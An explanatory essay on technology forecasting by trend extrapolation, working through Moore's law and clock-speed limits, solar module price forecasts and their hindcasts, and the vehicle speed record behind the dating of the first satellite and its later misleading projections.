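# When Single-Metric Extrapolation Predicts a Technology's Arrival and When It Misleads

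## How one number is used to date a technology

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict when a machine, material or process will exist, how well it will work and how fast it will spread. According to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), it grew into a discipline after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know which technologies would matter to its armed forces, and companies took it up in the 1960s and 1970s. Some forecasters collect the opinions of specialists, while others start from measurements. A popular method based on measurements is trend extrapolation, which *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) describes as fitting a line or curve to past data and then extending it into the future.

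In its simplest form, the method uses a single number that summarises how good a technology is, such as weight per horsepower for an aircraft engine or cost per watt for a solar panel. Engineers call this number a figure of merit, or metric. The forecaster picks a threshold, the value of the metric at which the technology should become possible or useful, and works out when the trend will reach it. The method is appealing because it needs little data and produces a date that anyone can later check.

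### The calculation

Suppose the metric has the value M0 in year t0 and multiplies by a factor g every year. In year t it will be M0 × g^(t − t0). Set that equal to the threshold M*, take logarithms, and the date t* comes out as

t* = t0 + ln(M*/M0) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The ratio M*/M0 is the gap that the technology still has to close. The formula also works for a metric that ought to fall, such as a cost: g is then below 1, M* is below M0, both logarithms are negative, and the minus signs cancel.

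A metric that doubles every year (g = 2) closes a gap of 1,000 in about 10 years (6.91 / 0.693). If it grows by 50% a year (g = 1.5), it takes about 17 years.

| Yearly growth factor g | Tenfold gap | 1,000-fold gap | Millionfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.5 | 5.7 years | 17 years | 34 years |
| 1.1 | 24 years | 72 years | 145 years |

The table also shows how early a forecast will be if the forecaster sets the threshold ten times too low. The error is the number of years in the tenfold column, however large the original gap. This is a tolerable 3.3 years at g = 2, but at g = 1.1 it is 24 years, which makes the forecast worthless for most purposes. Threshold errors matter less when growth is fast, which is one reason people who extrapolate the computing power behind AI can put up with thresholds that are uncertain by several factors of ten.

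A mistake about the growth rate, by contrast, causes a larger error in the predicted date when the gap is larger. Someone who assumes g = 2 when the true value is 1.5 will predict arrival about two years too early for a tenfold gap and 14 years too early for a millionfold one.

Moore's law shows how much the growth rate matters. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noted that the number of transistors (electronic switches) on a chip had doubled every year and forecast more than 65,000 of them by 1975, as Kogge (2011) recounts in *Introduction to CMOS VLSI Design*. In 1975 Moore revised his forecast, predicting that the count would soon double only every two years. This changes g in the formula from 2 to about 1.41, so a 1,000-fold increase takes 20 years instead of 10. The revised rate was accurate for Intel's own processors, whose doubling time Gelsinger (2001)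 put at 1.96 years in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, a conference paper by a senior Intel engineer.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The formula gives the right date for a technology only if the trend continues, the threshold is right, and nothing else the technology needs is scarce when the metric reaches that threshold. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

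The assumption forecasters discuss most is that the trend will continue. In *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, written for NATO's aerospace advisers in 1977, Hetman wrote that for this to hold, the factors that shaped the past must keep operating with only slight changes. Hetman considered this highly controversial beyond a certain distance into the future, and told analysts to "get behind the trend" and identify what was producing it. The shape of the curve is also hard to determine. Many technologies follow an S-curve, which climbs like an exponential at first and then flattens as it nears a ceiling. Early data often fit an exponential and an S-curve about equally well, but the two give very different dates.

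Many forecasters evidently do not routinely test their curves against data they had set aside. Tsai and colleagues read 327 studies in full and kept only the 25 that described their technique clearly, named their data and measures, and checked the forecasts against held-out data. But hindcasts, which give a method only old data and compare its forecasts with what happened next, now exist for many technologies, including solar panels.

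Past data on the metric cannot establish the threshold. Because nobody has built the technology yet, the forecaster has to estimate the threshold from theory, small-scale experiments, or an outside quantity that serves as an anchor, as a bird's weight and wing area might for a guess about an aeroplane. A forecaster can therefore know the trend precisely but the threshold only to within a factor of a hundred.

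A technology may also depend on something the metric doesn't measure. Computers offer a mild example. By Gelsinger's account, the clock speed of Intel's processors (the number of steps they take per second) rose fiftyfold over the 1990s, while the speed of the connection between the processor and the rest of the machine rose less than tenfold, and the delay in fetching data from main memory hardly changed. A single read from memory went from taking as long as a few instructions to taking as long as hundreds. A forecast of the speed of memory-hungry programs based on clock speed alone would have been far too optimistic. The National Research Council's forecasting committee considered such unevenness normal because the parts of a complex system improve at different rates, and it found that progress is more uneven in more complex systems. It also observed that the most disruptive products often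 combine two or more well-understood technologies, as smartphones do. It is hard to see how the trend in any one component could predict when such a product would arrive.

A missing factor is anything the technology needs to work or spread, other than the metric. The formula has no term for these factors, which typically include control, materials and integration with other equipment.

### The metric's date and the technology's date

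t* is the year in which the metric will reach a given value, such as a certain engine weight per horsepower or panel cost per watt. The technology's arrival is a separate event that often comes later.

"Arrival" is also ambiguous. Hetman complained that forecasters mix up several levels at which a prediction can apply, and he distinguished them: scientists acquire the necessary knowledge, someone demonstrates the capability in a laboratory, engineers build a full-scale prototype, a first customer puts it to use, many customers adopt it, and social and economic effects follow. Years or decades can separate neighbouring steps. A forecast of arrival may therefore be right about a working example and badly wrong about practical use, and nobody can score it until the forecaster says which is meant.

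Errors in the threshold and the growth rate can also cancel. A forecaster who expects a 100-fold gap and growth by a factor of 1.5 a year will predict that the technology is about 11 years away. If the gap is really 1,000-fold and the growth factor is 1.84, the technology will still arrive when predicted. A correct date is therefore weaker evidence for the method than it may seem.

### Two metrics for one chip

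The choice of metric can determine whether a forecast is accurate. In the 2001 paper, Gelsinger forecast that the microprocessor of 2010 would have 1 billion transistors and run at 20 to 30 gigahertz (billions of steps per second). Both forecasts assumed that recent growth would continue, with transistor counts and clock speeds each doubling about every two years. Intel's Core i7-980X, released in 2010, had 1.17 billion transistors and a clock speed of 3.33 gigahertz, according to the hardware database TechPowerUp. The transistor forecast was therefore close, while the clock speed forecast was too high by a factor of six to nine.

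Transistor count and clock speed have continued to diverge. A 2014 Intel processor had about eleven times as many transistors as one from 2004 but only a marginally higher clock speed, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling*. In March 2024 Intel (2024) announced a record clock speed of 6.2 gigahertz for a desktop processor as sold, still less than a third of the low end of the forecast for 2010. Transistor counts reached 336 billion in Nvidia's Rubin, an AI processor that Tech Briefs' *CES 2026* (2026) describes. Measured from the Core i7-980X, that is a doubling about every 1.9 years. This comparison somewhat overstates the growth, since Rubin is a data-centre part with two pieces of silicon in one package, but it shows no sign of a stall like the one in clock speed.

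The cause was heat. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor, and the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) sets out their rules. Suppose every dimension shrinks by a factor κ, typically 1.4 from one generation of chips to the next, and the voltage drops by the same factor. Then:

- κ² times as many transistors (about twice as many) fit on the same area;
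- each one can switch κ times as fast;
- each switch uses only 1/κ³ of the energy.

The product of the three is 1, so the chip gives off no more heat per unit of area than before, even though it has twice the transistors and a clock 40% faster. This is called Dennard scaling, and for decades it was a large part of why computers got faster.

Keeping power per unit of area constant depended on lowering the voltage, which became impractical in the early 2000s. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leak grows about tenfold for every 100-millivolt reduction in the voltage at which the transistor turns on. Once the leak, long too small to matter, began to add noticeably to a chip's total power, designers nearly stopped lowering voltages. The energy of a switch is proportional to the square of the voltage, so at a fixed voltage it falls only by a factor of κ per generation,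 and the product of the three factors becomes κ², or about 2. If clock speeds had kept rising at the old rate, each new generation would have given off twice as much heat per unit of area as the last. Air cooling reaches its limit at around 130 watts per chip, the rated power of the Core i7-980X. Manufacturers kept adding transistors but used them to build several slower processors side by side.

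A forecaster in 2001 could largely have foreseen the problem, and Gelsinger did. He warned that the power demands of existing trends would soon be prohibitive and that "business as usual" would not work, yet he closed the same paper with the projection of 20 to 30 gigahertz. Examining what drove the trend would have shown a second weakness. Gelsinger attributes the fiftyfold rise in clock speed over the 1990s to a gain of about 13-fold from better manufacturing and fourfold from redesign. Much of the redesign consisted of cutting the work done in each step. The National Research Council's computing committee measured a step in units of the delay of one basic circuit element, and found that it shrank from 60 to 90 such delays at the end of the 1980s to between 12 and 25 by 2003–2004, which left little more to cut.

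Intel had extrapolated a steep trend just before clock speeds stalled, but it had also made the opposite mistake. In 1989, after clock speeds had been flat for several years, its engineers extrapolated 20 years of data and forecast that a chip in 2000 would run at a little over 250 megahertz. Clock speeds began rising much faster soon afterward, and chips in 2000 ran several times faster than forecast. Intel made both mistakes despite having some of the best data in the world.

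How much a forecaster can rely on a metric depends on what they want to predict. Transistor counts were an excellent guide to how many operations a chip could perform at once, but a poor guide to how fast it could finish a program whose steps must run one after another.

### Forecasts, retrodictions and four questions

Sometimes the obvious metric shows no trend. Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2021), in *Anticipating the Next Technology*, examined 120 infantry weapons from the years 1200 to 2018, from longbows to assault rifles. The energy of the projectile as it leaves the weapon rose and fell over the centuries with no regular pattern. They then combined projectile speed, projectile mass, range and rate of fire into one composite metric, chose the weighting of each so that the result would follow a smooth curve, and got a very good fit.

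The fit is somewhat suspect because Kott and colleagues chose the weights to produce it. They recognised this danger and also fitted the weights using only the data a forecaster would have had at the start of a century, then checked the result against the century that followed. Much writing about past technologies skips this step. An author finds a metric whose curve passes through the right point at the right time, takes the threshold from the event itself, and presents the invention as predictable. This is a retrodiction, an explanation of a past event that nobody wrote down as a forecast beforehand. It may be true, but its author was free to discard every metric that did not work, which a forecaster cannot do.

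Nobody can know in advance whether a forecast is accurate, so evidence about the method has to come from past forecasts and the technologies they were about. We can find that evidence by asking four questions.

1. Did someone write the forecast down in advance? If not, the case is a retrodiction and counts for less.
2. Did the trend hold? This concerns the metric alone, and the answer can be yes even when the technology never appeared.
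3. Was the threshold right? Sometimes the technology worked well before the metric reached the supposed threshold, and sometimes the metric passed it and nothing happened.
4. How long after the metric crossed the threshold did the technology arrive, as a working example or in practical use, and what filled the gap?

Gelsinger made his forecast in February 2001, nine years ahead. The trend held for transistors but broke for clock speed. He set no threshold, because he was forecasting the chip's specifications, not a new machine that would become possible at 20 gigahertz. Aeroplanes, fusion power plants and capable AI systems are harder to date, because the forecaster also has to say what level of the metric is enough.

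## Solar panels: a cost trend that kept its course

A solar panel, or photovoltaic module, turns sunlight directly into electricity. The usual metric is the price per watt of capacity, where capacity is the power a panel delivers in full sunlight. Panels already worked before anyone began extrapolating their price, so a forecaster only had to predict how quickly they would get cheaper.

The price record starts at $256 a watt in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, as Farmer and Lafond report in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). The first practical use came two years later, on the satellite Vanguard I. From 1980 to 2013 the price fell by about 10% a year on average, from above $20 a watt to $0.82 (both in 2013 dollars). At the end of 2025 it was about $0.09, according to PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026), a summary of the industry's yearly roadmap.

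Prices did not fall as smoothly as these figures suggest. They rose for a while in the mid-2000s, and again by about 9% in 2025, after energy market reforms in China led companies to stop adding factories. *Global utility-scale solar levelized cost of electricity to decline 2% in 2025* (pv magazine USA, 2025) notes that manufacturers sold modules at or below production cost in 2024, so part of the latest fall in price came from lower margins rather than lower costs. Prices also now differ widely between countries. *Solar Panel Prices 2026* (Fazal, 2026) gives $0.11 a watt for China and $0.30 for the United States in September 2026, and *US module prices reach over $0.40/W after Section 232 rules* (2026) reports that the American price had passed $0.40 by December.

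### Wright's law and a fixed yearly fall

There are two common ways to extend such a trend. The simpler one, a generalised Moore's law, assumes that the cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. The other goes back to the engineer Theodore Wright (not one of the Wright brothers), who studied the cost of building aeroplanes in 1936. Wright's law holds that cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. In symbols,

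cost = c × Z^(−b)

where Z is cumulative production and c and b are constants. Each doubling of Z multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). For solar modules Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated b at 0.38, so each doubling leaves 77% of the previous cost. The fall of 23% is called the learning rate. The industry roadmap puts it at 26% for 1976 to 2025.

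If production grows exponentially, the two laws give the same forecast. When the logarithm of Z rises by r every year, the logarithm of the cost falls by b × r. For solar, r was 0.318, so cumulative production doubled about every 2.2 years, and b × r was 0.38 × 0.318 = 0.121. Lafond and colleagues got the same figure when they measured the yearly fall directly, without using production.

They then ran hindcasts with both laws on 51 technologies. In the vast majority, the two laws erred in the same direction and by a similar amount, and Wright's law was only slightly better. Even that small advantage is overstated, because they gave Wright's law the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would have to guess. An earlier comparison by Bailey and colleagues on 62 technologies, included in Tsai and colleagues' review, was more favorable to Wright's law, finding that production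 predicted prices better than time did over longer horizons.

The choice between Wright's law and a fixed yearly rule matters once production stops growing exponentially, which may be happening to solar now. Manufacturers shipped 706 gigawatts (billion watts) of modules in 2025, about the same as in 2024, according to TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025*. The world had 2.9 terawatts (trillion watts) installed at the end of 2025, according to de l'Epine (2026), who reports on the market for an International Energy Agency research programme. At 0.7 terawatts a year, doubling that total would take about four years instead of two. With a learning rate of 26%, Wright's law then predicts that prices will fall roughly 7% a year, and more slowly after that, while the fixed yearly rule still predicts a fall of 10% or more.

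It also matters for policy, because if producing more panels makes them cheaper, a government can push the price down by subsidising purchases. Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established this causal link. Cheaper panels also sell better, so some of the influence must run from price to production.

### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the fixed yearly fall, and they set out to learn how wrong such forecasts usually are. They modelled the logarithm of the cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

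y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change (the drift) and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks are permanent in this model, so if a shortage raises the price this year, next year's fall starts from the higher price. Fitting a straight line to the data instead implies that the price will return to the line. The forecast starts from today's price and applies the average yearly change over the last m years to each year ahead.

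This gives a formula for the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, in units of K²:

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from shocks that have not happened yet. The term τ²/m comes from having estimated the drift with only m years of data, and it dominates when the horizon is long and the record short. The fraction in front corrects for having to estimate K as well. With solar's K of 0.15, a typical error, expressed as a factor by which the forecast price is too high or too low, would be:

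| Years ahead | 5 years of price changes | 33 years of price changes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 8.3 | 2.4 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making forecasts from each past year, up to 20 years ahead, using only the previous five yearly changes. This gave 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The main reason seems to be that years of faster and slower progress come in runs. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this and set it to 0.63 so that the predicted errors would match the observed ones. Averaging the estimates for individual technologies would have given about 0.25, which their tests rejected. The width of their error bands therefore depends partly on fitting, although the way errors grow with time does not. At horizons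 beyond about 11 years, there was also some sign that progress had been slower than forecast.

### Which technologies get into the database

A more serious objection is that the sample was selected with hindsight. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had shown no statistically significant fall, among them crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity. This was reasonable because they were interested in improving technologies, but they applied the test to each technology's whole record. A forecaster in 1975 could not have known which costs would fall over the following decades. A product that got cheaper for six years and then returned to its old price would have produced some of the worst forecasts, but it would probably have failed the test and been dropped.

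The 53 remaining technologies are an odd mix. Farmer and Lafond class 39 of them as chemicals, a group that includes some metals, and much of the chemical data comes from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Those series stop just before the 1973 oil shock raised the price of the industry's main raw material. American milk, with a 79-year record, supplies about a fifth of all the forecasts. Farmer and Lafond found that giving every technology equal weight, or dropping a random half of them, made no real difference. But these checks only reweight or drop technologies already in the sample.

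Lafond and colleagues, who used nearly the same data, warn of a "strong sample bias" because the database comes from cost curves that other researchers had already published. People seldom publish a cost curve for something that did not get cheaper. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, write that the inflation-adjusted costs of the "vast majority" of technologies have stayed roughly constant. For example, equipment that captures carbon dioxide from fuel has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use.

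Studies that forecast arrival dates directly have the same weakness. Tsai and colleagues review one in which Cho and Anderson used 27 battle tanks from 1941 to 1978 to predict the release years of 11 later ones, with an average error of 3.3 years. All 11 were released, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on a tank that never appeared.

The hindcasts are good evidence that a cost that has fallen steadily for years will probably keep falling at a similar rate, and that the formula gives a decent idea of the uncertainty. They do not show how likely a new technology is to start on such a path. Nuclear power and solar panels came into use within a few years of each other in the 1950s. The price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 by 2013, while nuclear electricity became two or three times as expensive. For decades, expert forecasts of nuclear electricity's cost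 in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three.

### The forecast for solar and what followed

Farmer and Lafond also forecast solar module prices through 2030, starting from the 2013 price of $0.82. They expected the price to keep falling by about 10% a year and estimated a roughly 5% chance that it would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013.

Their trend puts the 2025 price at about $0.25 a watt in 2013 dollars, and their formula gives a 95% range of about $0.05 to $1.25. The actual price of $0.09 is well inside that range but little more than a third of the central forecast, and correcting for inflation would widen the gap. Prices fell by about 17% a year from 2013 to 2025. Some of the gap reflects factories selling at a loss, but only very large losses could account for most of it.

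They also worked through an example in which a rival technology costs a third as much as solar in 2013 and never gets cheaper. The dating formula gives ln(3)/0.10, or 11 years, so solar should match the rival's cost in 2024. By the end of 2024, modules sold for about $0.08, less than a third of the $0.27 threshold. The forecast date was too late, but it would not have badly misled anyone who planned around it.

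In an even earlier forecast, from 2010, Farmer and Makhijani used Wright's law to predict the cost of solar electricity in 2020. Way and colleagues judge that it came far closer than any of the official projections of the time. Farmer also co-wrote that assessment, but the official projections were so far off that the ranking is hard to dispute.

### Official projections

Many governments' climate and energy policies draw on projections by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, and on integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, energy use and the climate together. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected falls averaged 2.6% a year and were all below 6%, but the actual fall was 15% a year. Way and colleagues also examined the IEA's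 projections of the cost of solar electricity, going back to 2001. These were persistently too high, even those that assumed strong climate policy and rapid progress.

The IEA was just as cautious about growth. One of its most optimistic scenarios from the mid-2010s had solar panels producing 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. De l'Epine estimates that solar will probably meet more than 20% of electricity demand in more than ten countries in 2026.

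The modellers knew about Wright's law, and many used it. But in their models, cost also determined how much people built. Cheaper panels lead to more building, which makes panels cheaper again, and this feedback can produce absurd rates of construction. To prevent this, modellers limited growth and set "floor costs" below which the price could never fall. Actual prices then fell below one floor after another. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for such floors and leave them out.

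The IEA and the modelling teams call these numbers projections of what would follow from a scenario, not forecasts, though many readers have probably used them as forecasts. Trend extrapolation also underestimated the fall in cost, predicting 10% a year against an actual 15% or more, but its error was much smaller.

### Why the trend was a good guide

Extrapolating from price probably worked for solar panels mainly because they already did their job and price was what kept people from buying them. They had no single price threshold to cross, since satellite operators would pay hundreds of dollars a watt and each fall in price brought in customers who could not have afforded panels before. Those sales paid for further improvements and produced the long price record that extrapolation needs. Over 30 years, the energy solar panels supplied grew by an average of 44% a year.

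Manufacturers also make panels in enormous numbers, and making many small, similar units gives them many chances to learn. This is a popular explanation of the contrast with nuclear plants, but the evidence for it is fairly thin. Way and colleagues report that modular technologies, those made up of many similar units, tend to progress faster, but that modularity explains only a small fraction of the differences between technologies.

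A trend of this kind does not depend on one design. A newer type of solar cell overtook the dominant one in 2024 with no visible effect on the price curve. Hetman's advice to find out what produces a trend still applies, and silver is the obvious thing to watch. The modules shipped in 2025 contained about 21% of the world's silver supply. At the June 2026 price, the silver in a typical cell costs about 2.5 cents a watt, more than a quarter of the module's price. The roadmap projects that manufacturers will cut the amount by over a third within ten years and replace some of it with copper. If they can't, silver could set a floor of the kind the modellers imagined.

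### What the price of a module leaves out

Besides modules, a solar power system needs frames, inverters (which convert the current for the grid), land, labour, permits and a grid connection. These other costs have fallen more slowly, and modules now make up only about 30% of the cost of a system worldwide and less than 25% in China, according to TaiyangNews' *Global Solar Market Faces Pressure; Long-Term Growth Intact*. Halving the module price again would cut the cost of a system by about 15%.

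A better metric for buyers is the levelised cost of electricity, the average cost of a unit of power over a plant's lifetime, including construction and finance. For a typical solar farm, it rose by 6% in 2025 to $39 per megawatt-hour, according to pv magazine's *Solar LCOE to fall 30% by 2035, says BloombergNEF* (2026), citing the energy research firm BloombergNEF. That is below the $50 per megawatt-hour (five cents per kilowatt-hour) that the US Department of Energy once set as a target.

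Even this metric gives a unit of power the same value at noon as at midnight. All the panels in a region produce at the same time, so their power is worth less as more are installed. Spain had 397 hours of negative electricity prices in the first quarter of 2026 (pv magazine, 2026), more than a third of the quarter's daytime hours. Grid operators also increasingly order solar farms to switch off, a practice called curtailment. Batteries, which are also getting cheaper, help by moving power into the evening. Australian households added more than 10 gigawatt-hours of them in less than a year, according to *Global Solar Market Outlook 2026-2030* (2026). Way and colleagues estimate that electricity networks would also cost more, at $670 billion a year in 2050 with a rapid switch to clean energy, against $530 billion if fossil fuels stay dominant, though they expect cheaper energy to more than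 pay for the difference.

These missing factors have started to slow adoption, but only after solar had become very large. BloombergNEF expects the world to install 649 gigawatts in 2026, slightly less than in 2025 and the first yearly fall in records going back to 2000, according to Energy Connects' *Global Solar Growth Set to Slow for First Time, BNEF Says* (2025). Policy changes in China and the United States partly explain the fall. Jenny Chase, a BloombergNEF analyst, told PV Tech that low midday prices and curtailment are slowing the market "because the industry got big". The firm still expects solar to overtake coal as the largest source of electricity within six years, as Gombar reports in *Solar Set to Rule World's Power Supply*.

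Farmer and Lafond also extrapolated the growth of solar energy and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. Solar will not reach that share. The industry roadmap cites a scenario in which 63.4 terawatts of panels meet about 69% of the world's energy demand in 2050, so 20% would take about 18 terawatts. If BloombergNEF's forecasts for 2026 and 2027 are right, the world will have a little over 4. The adoption forecast was about four times too high, although the price forecast in the same paper turned out too cautious. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production strays from an exponential more easily than cost does, and that they had no good error estimate for production.

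## Vehicle speed: satellites, then supersonic airliners

The falling price of solar panels tracks a single product, while the record of top vehicle speed covers many, from horses to rockets, each of which got faster for a while and then levelled off. Extrapolating the speed record may have predicted the year of the first satellite four years in advance, but the same curve later gave very inaccurate forecasts.

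In his 1961 essay *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, the rocket engineer and science fiction writer G. Harry Stine describes a plot of the highest speed reached against the year. A person on horseback made about 30 mph, and a train made 128 mph in 1905. The aeroplane started at 30 mph in 1903 and reached 500 mph in the late 1930s, Mach 1 (the speed of sound, about 660 mph at high altitude) in 1947 and Mach 2 in 1952. Rockets came next. According to Stine, members of the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew this curve in 1953 to persuade people that space flight was close. They used it to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital velocity late in 1957 and escape velocity soon afterwards.

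A satellite needs to travel at about 17,400 mph, or orbital velocity, to keep circling the Earth, and a spacecraft needs about 25,000 mph, or escape velocity, to leave it for good. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and its Luna 1 probe reached escape velocity in January 1959. Experts did much worse, even after Sputnik. According to the editor's note to Stine's essay, the magazine *Look* pooled scientific opinion at the start of 1958 and put the first crewed satellite between 1970 and 1980, but Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961.

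### How good the evidence is

Stine wrote four years after Sputnik. The essay cites no report from 1953, reproduces no chart and names none of the officers. Stine worked closely with Colonel William O. Davis, a former chief of the office, and so probably heard the story from someone who knew, but also had a reason to tell it well. Soon after Sputnik, Stine guessed that a person would reach orbit in 1967, six years too late, which is odd for someone who already trusted the curve. A dated copy of the chart from before October 1957 would show that the prediction preceded Sputnik. Without one, we can't tell whether it was a forecast or a retrodiction.

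The date is also surprisingly exact for a curve that depends so much on the forecaster's choices. From 1903 to 1952, Stine's figures for aeroplanes grow by about 8% a year. Orbital velocity is 13 times Mach 2, so at that rate the dating formula puts it 33 years away, in 1985. Speed doubled from 1947 to 1952, and that faster growth gives 1971. Stine reports that science fiction writers who used a plain exponential expected space flight around 1975. But the German V-2 rocket had already passed 3,000 mph during the war, and doubling its 1944 speed every five years gives about 1956. Reasonable choices therefore give dates almost 30 years apart, and Stine doesn't explain which ones the officers made.

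### One curve over many machines

An envelope curve is a line drawn over the tops of the curves for successive devices. Hawxhurst (1974), in *Net Technical Assessment*, a study for the Pentagon's research agency, explains that each device has a short trend that flattens as it nears its practical limit, while the overall capability has a longer trend that continues because another device takes over. A forecaster in 1940 who extrapolated only the speed of propeller aircraft would have predicted a ceiling, while one who extrapolated the envelope would have predicted a much higher speed without having to say that jets and rockets would provide it.

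This is an advantage because nobody can list future inventions, but it depends on there always being another device and someone willing to pay for it. Hawxhurst gives the example of particle accelerators. Their energy had risen through one design after another, and the envelope pointed to about a million MeV (million electronvolts) between 1970 and 1975. No such machine appeared then because it would have cost too much. The forecasting literature showed few failures of this kind because it reprinted the same handful of envelope curves for at least a decade.

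### How much the missile programmes contributed

Rocket speed rose in the 1950s because the US and Soviet governments wanted missiles that could carry nuclear warheads to each other's territory. Such a missile must reach most of a satellite's speed. The US Air Force had been paying for studies of one, later called Atlas, since 1951, so its officers already knew which device might come next when they drew their curve. The Soviet equivalent, the R-7, first flew its full range in August 1957, and a modified version launched Sputnik that October.

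The date also depended on funding decisions. In March 1948 a panel of civilian scientists advising the US Defense Department concluded that a satellite was clearly feasible but that neither the Navy nor the Air Force had found a use that justified the cost, and it recommended waiting. The United States had no space programme until 1954 and spent little on one until 1956.

Scientists then set a deadline by planning the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research effort scheduled for 1957–58. *Exploring the Unknown*, a documentary history of the American space programme, traces the Year to an informal meeting at the physicist James Van Allen's home in 1950. In 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union both announced that they would launch satellites as part of the effort. From then on, anyone who read the newspapers could have forecast a launch in 1957 or 1958.

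The curve probably deserves credit for the rougher prediction that space flight was a few years away. This was much closer to the truth than the common view in 1953 that space flight was fantasy. The forecast was not simply self-fulfilling, since the Soviet engineers who built the R-7 were not relying on an American chart. But missile programmes determined the actual date of late 1957, and an analyst who had followed them could have done as well without any curve.

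### Infinite speed by 1982

Stine also extended the curve beyond 1961. On paper with a logarithmic speed scale, where exponential growth is a straight line, the curve still bent upward. Stine then compressed the time scale logarithmically as well, and it bent upward even there. A straight line on a scale of that kind, where time counts down to some year T, corresponds to

speed = C / (T − t)^k

where t is the year and C and k are constants. Speed becomes infinite in year T. For crewed vehicles Stine put that year at 1982 and thought it might come sooner.

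Stine had no idea how anyone would reach such a speed, but concluded that a major breakthrough must be coming within twenty years. This reasoning was circular, because Stine used an envelope that summarises past inventions as evidence for a future one. The same method led Stine to expect that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents, and that by 1981 a single person would control as much energy as the Sun gives off.

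In 1982 crewed spacecraft flew at orbital velocity, as Gagarin's had 21 years earlier. Only the Apollo crews had gone much faster, at about 25,000 mph on their way back from the Moon.

One problem with the forecast is that nothing can travel faster than light, at about 670 million mph. Hawxhurst advised forecasters to scale a metric against its theoretical limit, and illustrated this by printing the same speed data twice, under the captions "An invalid forecast" and "A valid forecast". The invalid one was a curve rising towards an asymptote. But Apollo flew at less than 0.01% of the speed of light, so something else must have stopped progress long before that limit mattered.

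Energy is a much tighter constraint. A rocket has to carry its own fuel, and the fuel it needs grows exponentially with the speed it wants to reach:

starting mass / final mass = e^(Δv / u)

Here Δv is the total change in speed and u is the speed of the exhaust. Getting into orbit takes a Δv of about 9.4 kilometres per second, allowing for drag and gravity. The best chemical fuels in use give an exhaust speed of around 4.5 kilometres per second, so the rocket must start out about eight times as heavy as it ends up. For twice the Δv the ratio is 8², or about 64, and for four times it is 8⁴, or about 4,000. Launching in stages reduces the starting mass, but that mass still grows exponentially with Δv. Nuclear engines could in principle do better, but nobody has put one into service to launch people.

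There was also little demand for higher speeds. Governments had wanted orbital velocity for missiles and satellites, and escape velocity for a race to the Moon, but nobody had a comparable reason to pay for carrying people at 100,000 mph.

### Where aircraft speed stopped

Aeroplanes show the effect of demand more clearly, because their speeds stopped rising while engineers still knew how to go faster. *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, by AI Impacts, uses official records from 1903 to 1976, taken from a Wikipedia list that AI Impacts did not check. The record rose by an average of 16 mph a year until the mid-1950s. In 1956 a British research aircraft, the Fairey Delta 2, set a record that the earlier trend would not have reached for another 19 years. From then until 1965 the record rose by 129 mph a year.

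Part of that sudden jump comes from the list's rules, which exclude aircraft that need another plane to carry them into the air. American rocket planes launched from bombers had flown at twice the speed of sound before 1956.

An SR-71, an American reconnaissance aircraft, set the last record in the series in July 1976 by flying at 2,193 mph, and that record still stands. Lockheed's YF-12A, an interceptor version of the same design, had already reached 2,070 mph in the mid-1960s, so the record rose by only about 120 mph in the final decade. If the pace of 1956–65 had continued, the record would now be about 10,000 mph.

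In 1956, aircraft speeds seemed likely to keep rising. According to *The Closing of the Aviation Frontier*, a history in the magazine Invention & Technology, the experimental X-2 reached Mach 3.2 that year, and another company was designing a fighter for Mach 3.7. At such speeds, air friction heated the skin of the SR-71 past 600 degrees Fahrenheit, which is too hot for aluminium. Lockheed built the plane from titanium, which was so hard that a drill bit wore out after 17 holes. Despite these difficulties, the SR-71 flew routinely at Mach 3.2.

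Military customers gave up on higher speeds. The Air Force planned a fleet of 62 Mach 3 bombers, the B-70, until the White House cut the order to a prototype in 1959, largely because missiles could do the same job. In 1960 a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane at the altitude where the B-70 was supposed to be safe. The YF-12A, flying at Mach 3.2, destroyed a target aircraft 120 miles away, but Defense Secretary Robert McNamara judged that slower and cheaper interceptors would do. He refused to spend the money Congress had voted for production and had the tooling for the SR-71 and related aircraft cut up. Fighters since then have mostly stayed below Mach 2.5.

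The rocket kept the vehicle speed record rising in 1957 and took away much of the reason to make aeroplanes faster.

### Dating fighters by several attributes

American fighters kept improving after 1960, but mostly in ways that top speed doesn't capture, such as agility and electronics. The F-104 could exceed Mach 2 in the mid-1950s, so a forecaster using only the speed trend would have predicted many 1970s fighters about twenty years too early.

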